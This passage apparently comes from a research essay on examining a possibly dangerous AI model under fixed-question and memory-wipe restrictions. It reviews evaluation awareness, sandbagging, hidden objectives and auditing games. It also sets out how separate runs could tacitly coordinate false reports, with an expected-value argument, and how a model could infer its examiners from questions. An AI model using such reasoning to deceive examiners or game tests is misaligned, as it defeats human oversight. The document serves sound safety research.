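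Dividing the answers among several readers limits how much persuasion builds up in any one person, but it exposes more people. Suppose each of five readers has an independent 5% chance of being persuaded to favour loosening a control. The chance that at least one is persuaded is then about 23%. If any reader can loosen the control alone, dividing the answers may have increased the risk. If loosening it takes a majority, the chance that enough readers are persuaded is about 0.1%.

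That last figure depends heavily on the readers being independent, and they probably aren't. They work in the same place, have similar training and read answers from the same model, so an argument that convinces one may well convince the others. They also talk to each other. A reader who believes in the flaw in the shutdown test can explain it to her colleagues better than the model did, and they have less reason to distrust her. Keeping the readers apart until they have all submitted their scores would help, but they will have to discuss their findings afterwards.

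A delay between reading the answers and changing any control might help, because much of the effect would fade. In the donation experiment, talking to the AI had no detectable effect about four and a half months later on how much people gave from a new bonus, but the money they had given on the day was gone. A loosened control may be just as hard to take back, so it makes sense to wait before deciding. If examiners are like the people in the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect would remain after a month, and a laboratory in a hurry may not accept a longer wait.

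Examiners can also measure the effect on themselves, as the experiments did with their participants. Before and after the study, each reader rates how strict the controls should be. Other readers do the same with answers from an ordinary model, to show how much opinions change anyway. With five or ten readers, this would detect only a very large shift, and it couldn't distinguish a reader the model had manipulated from one who had learned something true. The laboratory would at least have a record of what its readers thought before they began.

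## What a model can infer and coordinate without memory

A model that starts every query afresh has no memory of its examiners, but it may still contain or receive a good deal of information about them. Under the full protocol, each answer is aᵢ = f(w, qᵢ, uᵢ). The random numbers uᵢ carry no information about the examiners, so any such information must be in the weights w or the question qᵢ.

The model's weights contain whatever it learned in training about laboratories, their staff and their tests. A question also reveals something about its writer, intentionally or not. If she had already read some of the model's answers, her question may contain clues about her reaction to them. The three restrictions affect these sources of information differently.

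| Source of knowledge | Memory wipe | Fixed list | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The question's own content | No effect | Reviewers can check it beforehand | Fewer questions, but each reveals as much |
| Clues from earlier answers | Removes the record, but not clues in the next question | Closes it within a round | Fewer chances for clues |

A model without memory can still learn about its examiners. If they also fix the list of questions in advance, that only prevents the model from learning how they reacted to its answers in the current round.

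### What training teaches about examiners

Developers train models on published text, including safety research, descriptions of tests and the reports that laboratories release with new models. If the three-week examiner has written papers about badly scored shutdown tests, the model may have learned about her concerns before she asks anything. Even if it can't identify her, it may be able to predict what people in her job tend to find convincing. Freezing the weights before anyone writes the list of questions keeps those questions out of training, but not the general style of such questions. A later model trained on transcripts of earlier studies would learn even more.

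Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reason about whoever is scoring it. OpenAI calls this metagaming and gives an example from a test about falsifying a survey. In its written reasoning, the model considered which answer to the board would earn the highest reward, and it used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. A model could carry this habit into a study that gives no rewards and try to score well with a grader who doesn't exist.

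### What a question gives away

The model may infer from some features of the protocol that it is in a study. For example, it might be asked, "In no more than 100 words, explain whether an AI system should let its operators shut it down." The model can tell from this question that its author is interested in shutdown, limits the length of answers and has no practical task in mind. The lack of other context is also a clue, because people who want help usually supply a document or explain their problem.

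Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assumes one query in ten is a test, and that polished questions about shutdown are fifty times as common in tests as in ordinary use. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this question comes from a test is:

(0.1 × 50) / (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.85

The examiner could reword the question to remove the clues she notices. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong argued that she can't know how many clues would remain. He used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. An ideal reasoner could use it to decide how probable each explanation of the text is, favouring simple ones. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, but a superintelligence would approximate them better than people can. It would therefore draw conclusions from the question that the examiner couldn't foresee, and she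 wouldn't know that she had given anything away. Armstrong made an exception for "certain closed situations", which might include an arithmetic problem that a program generates at random.

The length of a question limits how many bits it can carry. With the vocabulary of 131,072 tokens from the earlier calculation, an 80-token question carries at most 1,360 bits. But picking out one person from eight billion takes only about 33 bits, so this limit offers little protection.

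Armstrong ranked limiting an oracle's input below resetting it because any question can give so much away. This seems right for a superintelligence. Examiners can test a reset by running the queries again on a fresh machine, but they have no comparable test for what a much more capable reader would infer from a sentence. With present models, they can at least show each question to an ordinary model, ask what it infers about the author, and remove the clues it finds, though the dangerous model may infer more.

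The same worry about a hidden agent led Bengio and colleagues in 2025 to suggest leaving the Scientist AI out of its own questions, or asking about an imaginary world in which it is disconnected. That world must be consistent with what the AI has learned, because a conditional probability is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the question assumes something the AI considers impossible, both parts of the ratio are zero, so any answer is consistent with it. A hidden agent could then choose whichever answer suited it.

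An examiner can leave AI out of a question about cancer research, but she often wants to know about the model itself. She can ask how another AI system should respond to shutdown, though the answer may reflect only what the model thinks she wants to hear about other systems. If she asks what the model itself would do, she reveals that she is studying it.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen ordinary interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

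*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model was asked up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was meant to get something done or to measure the model. The score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The study had no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would do better.

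These transcripts also contain the model's replies, and some record long coding sessions, so they offer more clues than a single question would. In a separate comparison, six models each judged transcripts of real use produced by all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this assumes that the model answers honestly, and that assumption is least safe for a model that examiners already suspect of deception.

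Researchers can read a model's activations instead of trusting its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the activations of six models. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model. The activations therefore contain information about which kind of prompt the model is processing, but this result doesn't show that the model uses it.

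Results from 2025 were similar for older models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a model internally represented the distinction between evaluation and deployment without being explicitly trained to make it, and suggested that models could easily recognise the deception tests of the time as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) linked awareness to model size. However, one of its prompt sets includes the question "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", which itself tells the model that it is being evaluated.

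Models can still indicate that they are in an evaluation after being told that they are in real use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) tested this by telling them so in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. They still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the style of the prompt. With no system prompt, the rate was about as high or higher. The style of a prompt could outweigh an explicit statement about where it came from.

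Under the full protocol, every query is a test, so a model that always assumed it was being tested would never be wrong. Armstrong proposed that an oracle's users check a random sample of its answers, selected only after the oracle had answered, so that it couldn't tell which questions were tests. That works for an oracle with real work to do, but examiners who run a model only to study it have no real work among which to hide the tests.

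### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise a test matters to the examiners only if it changes the model's answers. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that tests could, it seemed, largely be told apart from real use by the model's activations. The company had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects". But some of its evidence about behaviour comes from tests, where a model that was hiding something would be most careful.

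Researchers can also suppress the activity linked to awareness of being tested and see how the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed behaviour relevant to safety. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing this activity made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. This suggests that ordinary tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was, at least on misuse. Even with the activity suppressed, the model behaved badly less often than two earlier Claude models did without the intervention.

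A model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions can miss that awareness. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI therefore says it measures metagaming "as verbalized". It uses the term "oversight gaming" only when the model also acts on such thoughts in a way that undermines what the test was meant to show.

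Measures of a model's awareness of being tested can disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, says that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than recent models, while Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite. Anthropic also ran the model, with good results, in sandboxes that the company believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates the model's awareness.

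A model may also exploit a test without hiding its goals. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57% after a better check flagged 11 unintended solutions. Li and colleagues cite the model's performance on this test as an example of a model cheating by using its knowledge that it is being tested. The score barely changed, but even one such answer could mislead an examiner who relied on it.

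### How separate runs could follow one plan

If each run can recognise a test by itself, each can give the same careful answer, and the answers will agree although no run has seen another. This takes no plan. For separate runs to pursue a common plan, more has to be true:

1. The runs have the same weights, so similar questions tend to lead them to similar decisions.
2. Each run works on the assumption that other runs are answering similar questions.
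3. The model cares about something beyond its own answer, such as whether the laboratory loosens a control.
4. Some plan serves that aim, and each run can find its part in it from the weights and its own question.

Therefore, separate runs can act on a common plan without contact.

The model could learn about other runs from its training, because published research describes how laboratories ask a model the same question many times. It is harder to establish that the model cares about later outcomes. A model that cared only about the score for its present answer would have no reason to help loosen a control next month.

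Caring about the outcome may not be enough if one answer can't bring it about. Suppose a single false report of a flaw in the shutdown test would look like a mistake and cost the model some trust, which it values at −1. The same report from most runs would persuade the laboratory to drop the test, which it values at +10. An honest answer is worth 0. If p is the chance that most other runs make the report, the expected value of making it is:

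10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

This is positive whenever p is more than 1/11 (about 9%). If the run treated the others as strangers, it might estimate that p is close to zero and answer honestly. But if it reasoned that the others share its weights and have a similar question, so they will probably decide as it does, it might estimate that p is close to one. Its decision is evidence of what they will do, even if it doesn't cause them to lie.

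Runs can coordinate most easily on a plan in which they all do the same thing. Coordination is harder when they need to do different things, as in the earlier example of two oracles that each supply half of a dangerous message. Different questions could lead the runs to take different roles, but if the questions are identical, only chance can make the runs differ.

### Experiments on choosing alike

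Game theorists have long studied how people coordinate without talking. If two strangers each have to name a number from 1 to 100, and win a prize only if their numbers match, many people choose 1, 50 or 100. These numbers are focal points, options that stand out to both players even though the rules don't favor them.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. The researchers gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models either picked an option, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to match the partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about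 1 and perfect agreement on five options scores 5.

When asked to match a partner, people scored 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions. Three large Llama models, with their answers pooled, scored 2.24, and two large Qwen models scored 1.92. On the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, Llama 2.50 and Qwen 2.14, although the paper's text says people scored higher. Models from the same family matched more often than a mixture of families. Runs with identical weights would presumably match at least as often as models from the same family.

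The models seem to have matched mainly because they have similar habits. Offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match mostly chose Florida, while models tended to choose whichever option came first. When a prompt recommended the option least like the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. Asking GPT-oss-120B to reason for longer didn't help. Its logs contain elaborate arguments, after which it often picked the first option anyway. On a question about prizes, models scored slightly higher when they simply picked an option (2.80) than when they tried to match (2.71).

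These results support the premise that similar models make similar decisions, but they give little evidence that the models reasoned well about one another. Runs are therefore likely to agree even without a plan, but models like these may find it harder to carry out a plan that requires each run to anticipate the others. The models tested were mostly open models, though, and a model that a laboratory withholds as dangerous may reason much better. The experiments also involved harmless choices, usually with explicit instructions to match, so they don't test whether a model would coordinate against its examiners.

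Another of the paper's games comes closer to dividing up a plan. Two players see several discs on a board and, without talking, each decide which player should get each disc. If they agree, that player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, they each lose a fifth of that value. A good rule is to give each disc to the nearer player. A language model playing against recorded human choices earned the two sides 60.8 points in total, compared with 51.5 when people played both sides. The positions on the board gave the players different roles without any need for messages.

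### Making coordination harder

One reply is to train the model to care only about the reward for its present answer, which would remove its reason to coordinate. Armstrong and O'Rorke relied on this for their low-bandwidth Oracle. Bengio and colleagues would go further by training their Scientist AI on a fixed dataset, with an objective that no event in the world can affect. Both proposals assume that the finished model has the aims its designers intended. In OpenAI's survey example, the model wrote that it cared only about its grade for that conversation, but one line of reasoning is weak evidence about what a model wants in general. An examiner who receives a finished model can't change its training, so she can only hope that it has the intended aims. Even if it does, separate runs can still make the same mistake.

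Examiners can also vary the questions so that the runs have less in common. Reordering the options would prevent runs from agreeing only because the model always chooses the first one. Rewording the questions would help if the model's choice depended on particular words. Neither would help much if training had given the model a general policy, such as casting doubt on any shutdown test, because it could recognise the subject however the examiners phrased it. If they vary the subject as well, they lose the repeated measurements that would show whether an answer is typical.

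Researchers can compare the model with differently trained models. Armstrong argued that if several oracles can't communicate, a lie works only if they all happen to choose the same one. He thought this was unlikely if the oracles differ a lot and don't know each other's motives, and he considered it a rare case where limiting their input would be useful. Aharon and colleagues give a formal reason to expect less agreement between such models. If two players rank possible outcomes by how much each outcome stands out, and their rankings differ, there may be no outcome that both rank first. Runs with the same weights should have nearly the same ranking.

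The comparison depends on the models being different enough. Different companies train on much of the same public text, and a question can itself point to a common choice. Models from several families agreed much more when Aharon and colleagues prompted them to consider what people in Nottingham would choose. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern that agreement among Anthropic's evaluators may reflect shared assumptions, because they come largely from the same family as the model they assess.

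The other model must also be able to answer the question. An ordinary model can help examiners judge whether the alleged flaw in a shutdown test is real, because they can run the test on it. But it has no special information about what the dangerous model would do if someone tried to shut it down.

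## What researchers lose when they cannot follow up

A fixed list hides an examiner's reactions from the model, but it also stops her from using one answer to choose the next question. Depending on what she is looking for, the search may take no more questions than it would with follow-ups, or it may take a hundred times as many.

### Finding a turning point

Suppose an examiner gives a model a 1,024-word memo about a laboratory and asks for advice. The model gives ordinary advice when it sees only the first few words, but argues against shutdown controls when it sees the whole memo. To find the word that triggers this argument, she shows the model the first t words in a fresh context, for various values of t, and checks whether the argument appears. Assume for now that there is a single turning point, so the argument is absent at every shorter length and present from then on.

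A researcher who can follow up needs 10 queries to narrow 1,024 possible positions to one. She starts with the first 512 words. If the argument appears, she tries the first 256 next, and if it doesn't, she tries the first 768. Each answer halves the number of positions left.

With a fixed list, she needs 1,023 queries. To tell a turning point at word 700 from one at word 701, she has to show the model exactly 700 words, because every other length gives the same result in both cases. The same is true of every other pair of neighbouring words, so her list has to contain every length from 1 to 1,023.

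She could also work in rounds, where a round is a batch of queries fixed together. In the first of two rounds, she could try 32 words, 64 words and so on up to 992, which takes 31 queries and narrows the search to a block of 32 positions. Another 31 queries would find the word. In general, with n positions and r rounds, she splits the remaining positions into n^(1/r) equal blocks each time, and the total number of queries is:

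r(n^(1/r) − 1)

| Rounds | Queries per round | Total queries | Bits the last round's questions reveal about earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The last column assumes that every turning point is equally likely. In the ten-round search, the tenth query always shows an odd number of words. There are 512 (2⁹) odd lengths, one for each combination of the nine earlier answers, so a model that knew how the researcher was searching could work out all nine from the length alone. As in a branching plan, this matters less if a program, rather than the researcher, decides whether the argument has appeared.

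Allowing a second round cuts the number of queries from 1,023 to 62, which also leaves the researcher much less to read. Going from five rounds to ten removes only five more queries, so most of the benefit comes from the first chance to follow up. At the invented risk of 0.1% per answer used earlier, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 64% for 1,023 independent answers and 6% for 62. In this example, fixing the whole list in advance makes it much harder to keep the number of queries small, unless software checks the answers for her.

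She does learn more from the long list. Suppose the argument appears at 300 words, disappears at 500 and returns at 800. The fixed list would show all three changes, but the ten-query search would find only the one at 800. The search is also more fragile, because one unusual early answer sends it into the wrong half of the memo.

How much she loses also depends on what kind of question she can ask. If she writes the positions 0 to 1,023 as ten-digit binary numbers, she can identify any position with ten questions fixed in advance: "Is the first digit a 1?", "Is the second digit a 1?" and so on. With the memo, she has nobody reliable to answer such questions, because the model may not know its own turning point, and she would have little reason to believe it if it claimed to.

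But suppose a single word triggers the argument, whatever surrounds it. The researcher can then prepare ten edited memos, each keeping only the words whose binary number has a 1 in a particular position. The argument appears whenever the trigger is among the words kept, so ten fixed queries are enough to identify the trigger. However, a memo with half its words missing makes little sense, and the model may react to that instead.

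### How much each round is worth

The saving from rounds in the memo example is close to the best possible. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei and Paparas, 2020) shows that searching an ordered list of n items in k rounds takes a number of queries proportional to k·n^(1/k) for a given chance of success, even if the searcher chooses queries at random. The paper also analyses unordered lists, where looking in one place gives no hint about any other. To be almost certain of finding one item among 1,024, a searcher needs about 1,024 queries in one round and an average of 768 in two. With unlimited rounds the average is still about 512, because seeing earlier answers only lets the searcher stop once the item turns up. If a model misbehaves only when it sees an exact password, and otherwise shows no sign of this, following up will hardly help an examiner find the password.

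Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, cite the general rule that 2^q − 1 fixed queries can replace q yes-or-no queries that depend on one another, because the fixed list includes every question that might have come up. For ten queries this is 1,023, so the memo is the worst case for a ten-question search with yes-or-no answers. But if each answer could take any of 100 forms that called for different follow-ups, three questions in a row would require a list of 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 questions. Answers in free prose can take so many forms that nobody could write down every follow-up beforehand.

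Canonne and Gur's theorem shows that losing even one round of follow-up can greatly increase the number of queries a program needs to decide whether a large object has some property, where each query inspects one part of the object. For a wide range of k, they construct a property that a program can check with roughly k queries if it has k chances to follow up. If it has only k − 1 chances, it needs a number of queries proportional to n, the size of the problem.

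The construction uses a list of n numbers, each giving a position in that list. The program reads the first number, goes to the position it gives, and repeats this k times to find out whether the last number is even. Each step depends on the number read in the step before, so the program can't skip ahead. Canonne and Gur concede that this property is arguably contrived, but they prove a weaker version for a natural question about cycles in networks. *Improved Bounds for Testing Forbidden Order Patterns* (2017) gives a single natural property that gets easier to test as the number of rounds grows.

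A more encouraging theorem concerns slot machines with unknown average payouts. A gambler has T plays and wants to lose as little as possible compared with always playing the best machine. This loss is called regret. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, study a gambler who must choose the plays in M batches and sees the results only at the end of each batch, much as doctors treat groups of patients in a clinical trial. With K machines, the best achievable regret in the worst case is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

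√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

For 10,000 plays, the second factor is 10,000 with one batch, about 460 with two, 190 with three and 140 with four. With no limit on batches, it is 100. Gao and colleagues also prove that choosing batch sizes as results come in has essentially no advantage over fixing them at the start. Examiners could therefore register the size of each round in advance and lose little.

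Knowing from the start which machines exist gives the gambler a large advantage over an examiner who doesn't know what behaviour to look for. If an examiner has fifty suspicions about a model and wants to know which are right, her problem resembles the gambler's, and a few rounds should be enough. But if each discovery suggests a possibility she hadn't considered, her problem is closer to the chain of positions, and every lost round may matter.

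### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing games give some evidence about which of these problems examiners face. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave human teams a model trained to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how the reward is calculated. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The teams now know the answer and can't replay the game with a fixed list of questions, so the result can't show how much of their success came from following up.

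AI agents can play the game as often as researchers like, because each run starts without the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an agent with access to chat, the training data and the model's internals uncovered the hidden goal in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and another agent pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

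Anthropic also published the log of one run of about 780 turns, which shows where earlier answers mattered. By turn 30 the agent had guessed that training had given the model a commercial bias. At turn 126 it searched the training data for the odd habits it had noticed and found more than 175 matches, along with a fictional study of biases in the training process. By turn 132 it had concluded instead that the model had learned its habits from documents about invented research. Another search at turn 606 found more than 25 further habits in the documents.

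The agent could hardly have searched for these habits before it had seen some of them. But it searched a collection of documents instead of questioning the model, so the searches gave the model no information about what interested the agent. The risk of revealing that came afterwards, when the agent used its findings to write its next questions to the model. Some other steps needed no follow-up. From turn 658, the agent questioned the model about one subject after another, including beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, and an examiner could write a survey like that in advance.

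Following up may also have misled the agent. Its final report lists 139 behaviours, including some that are common in ordinary chatbots, such as preferring long answers and giving several examples when one would do. The agent was 95% confident that the model had learned from coordinated fabrications in many fields. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this kind of error.

### Varied questions and good clues

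Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses at what the behaviour was. When the agent used ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

Three tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. With each tool, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts, and the agent received all the answers together. The prompts used unusual formats, such as having the studied model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, these formats did no better than ordinary chat. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking many different questions at once, which is also possible with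 a fixed list.

The agent could give the second model hints and follow up on the answers, so this doesn't show that a fixed list would have been enough. The improvement was largest for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and it mostly disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

In one case, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up by comparing how the model treated people from different laboratories, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A fixed list could have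 included the prompts that produced the clue, but it could have included the comparison between laboratories only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

The agent also found the model's tendency to criticise AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's activations into recognisable features. The features came from 50 general prompts written in advance. Several features concerned regulation, and the agent used this clue to decide what to ask about next.

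A clue helps only if the investigator interprets it correctly. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected results. For this model, the same tool produced features about the format of programming tests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one. Following up lets researchers check a hypothesis, but they still have to think of it.

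A list of prepared scenarios can also narrow an investigation. Petri, the automated auditing tool, turned 106 prepared scenarios into conversations with each model, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 that scored as most concerning or bizarre. With these summaries, the agent found a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. The scenarios were largely about high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read the summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often. An examiner who reads the results of a fixed list before exploring may similarly focus too much on what the list was written to test.

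### When more questions did not help

Auditors can fail even when they are free to ask anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could question the models freely, study their activations and compare them with a weaker model known to be harmless.

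The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three decoys as sandbaggers. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of a genuinely weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural, while the decoys' habits looked suspicious. A sandbagger could also answer any follow-up question as the weaker model would. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, questioning had mostly worked.

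The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct test answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, and the team caught the sandbagger it had missed earlier. But it still misclassified three of the five models, partly because such training sometimes improves harmless models too. The study covered one team and one set of models, and Taylor and colleagues say it can't support any estimate of how often such methods succeed. It shows that an examiner with complete freedom to follow up can still fail if the model's answers don't contain the evidence she needs.

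### Real conversations as a fixed list

The best evidence for what fixed inputs can do comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Software graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. Williams and colleagues then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those after release. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

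Like a scripted conversation, these openings count as fixed questions even when they contain several turns, because the users in them were reacting to the older model. The new model sees how people responded to replies that may resemble its own. It can learn something about people in general from this, but nothing about the examiners who will read its answer.

The method usually predicted correctly whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that have caused trouble before, got it right in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all kinds of misbehaviour with changes that large, the method was right in 84% of cases.

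The forecasts were less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they came closer than the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better. They did best on behaviours that changed a lot, where they came closer for 8 of 11. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, not to the choice of conversations. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

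The team registered a first set of these forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, then improved the simulation and filed a new set on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues corrected errors in the comparison figures, and they no longer treat the advantage over OpenAI's usual test as confirmed for exact rates.

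Real conversations also help examiners because they don't look like tests. A separate run of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

The method has serious blind spots when used to study a dangerous model. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The model also writes just one reply, so the method can't show what it would do as it learned about a user over several weeks. Williams and colleagues found little benefit from simulating further turns, but they were measuring everyday misbehaviour, not patient manipulation. The conversations also come from people using an older model, who may never have asked for the dangerous things the new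 one can do.

Tools add a further difficulty, because a model that edits files or contacts websites needs something that responds. Giving it the real systems could cause the harm that researchers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using copies of the code and records of past responses. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. They tested this on coding work by OpenAI's own staff, where good records existed. Examiners could have much more trouble imitating a system that nobody has recorded.

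### Measuring a known behaviour and finding a new one

Discovering that a model does something is a different task from estimating how often it does it. In Anthropic's results from July 2025, one agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had already described, and 88% of its runs produced a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent looked for unknown behaviours through hundreds of conversations and found 7 of 10, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts. The two figures measure different things, so they can't show exactly how much harder discovery is.

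A fixed list suits the first task very well. Once examiners have defined a behaviour and decided how to recognise it, they learn little from changing the questions halfway through. The main limit is the number of queries. Examiners need roughly 3/p queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, where p is the share of answers that contain it. Detecting calculator hacking at its actual rate in GPT-5.4 would take about 8,500 queries. Two hundred queries would reliably reveal only behaviours that appear in at least 1.5% of answers.

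Fixed inputs can also lead to discoveries if the behaviour appears and somebody recognises it. When Williams and colleagues looked back at GPT-5.1, which introduced calculator hacking, they found that an automated review of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. But this is only one fairly common behaviour, and they found it with hindsight. For GPT-5.4, with about 700,000 sampled conversations, they calculated that they should notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that their review never overlooks a behaviour that appears ten times or more.

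Examiners with a small budget can look for rare behaviours by asking questions that are likely to provoke them. The three-week examiner could fill her list with questions about shutdown and learn far more about that subject than she would from random conversations. But the results would not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and she might miss a problem in a subject she hadn't thought of. If one answer surprised her, she would have a single example and no way to find out what had caused it until the next round.

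### The case for deeper access

Some people who want independent assessments of AI argue that questions are too weak a tool in any case. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), Tlaie, an independent researcher, and Farrell, who works for the policy organisation Pour Demain, write that current external assessments mostly amount to asking a machine whether it is safe, which they compare to doing biology without a microscope. They mainly argue that a model may behave differently in different settings, and no outsider can test them all. Inspecting its internal workings might reveal a harmful ability that none of the test questions would bring out.

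Assessors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words. An arrangement just short of full access lets assessors run any process on the model without copying it. Full access gives them the weights.

The auditing games support this argument only in part. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had to train the models before they could catch the second sandbagger, and Anthropic found that internal tools and searches of the training data were key to its agent's success. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, however, the best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that used activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with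 the stronger training against confession. The agent's success rate was only 22.3% with one tool that altered activations to make a model more honest, which led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

Deeper access and the freedom to follow up are also separate. An examiner can read a model's activations while it answers a fixed list of questions, or converse freely with it without seeing its internals. Training is harder to combine with the restrictions because it changes the weights, which the protocol requires her to freeze. She could choose the training example before the first answer, train a copy, ask it the listed questions and then delete it. Her reactions would not affect the process, but she would have to guess in advance which ability the model might be hiding.

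Deeper access also carries risks. Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote assessments could expose a model to theft or tampering. They would prefer assessors to work on the developer's premises but consider this unfeasible at present. Theft matters more when developers consider a model too dangerous to release, because a thief with the weights can run it without restrictions.

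## Ways to recover exploration under the restrictions

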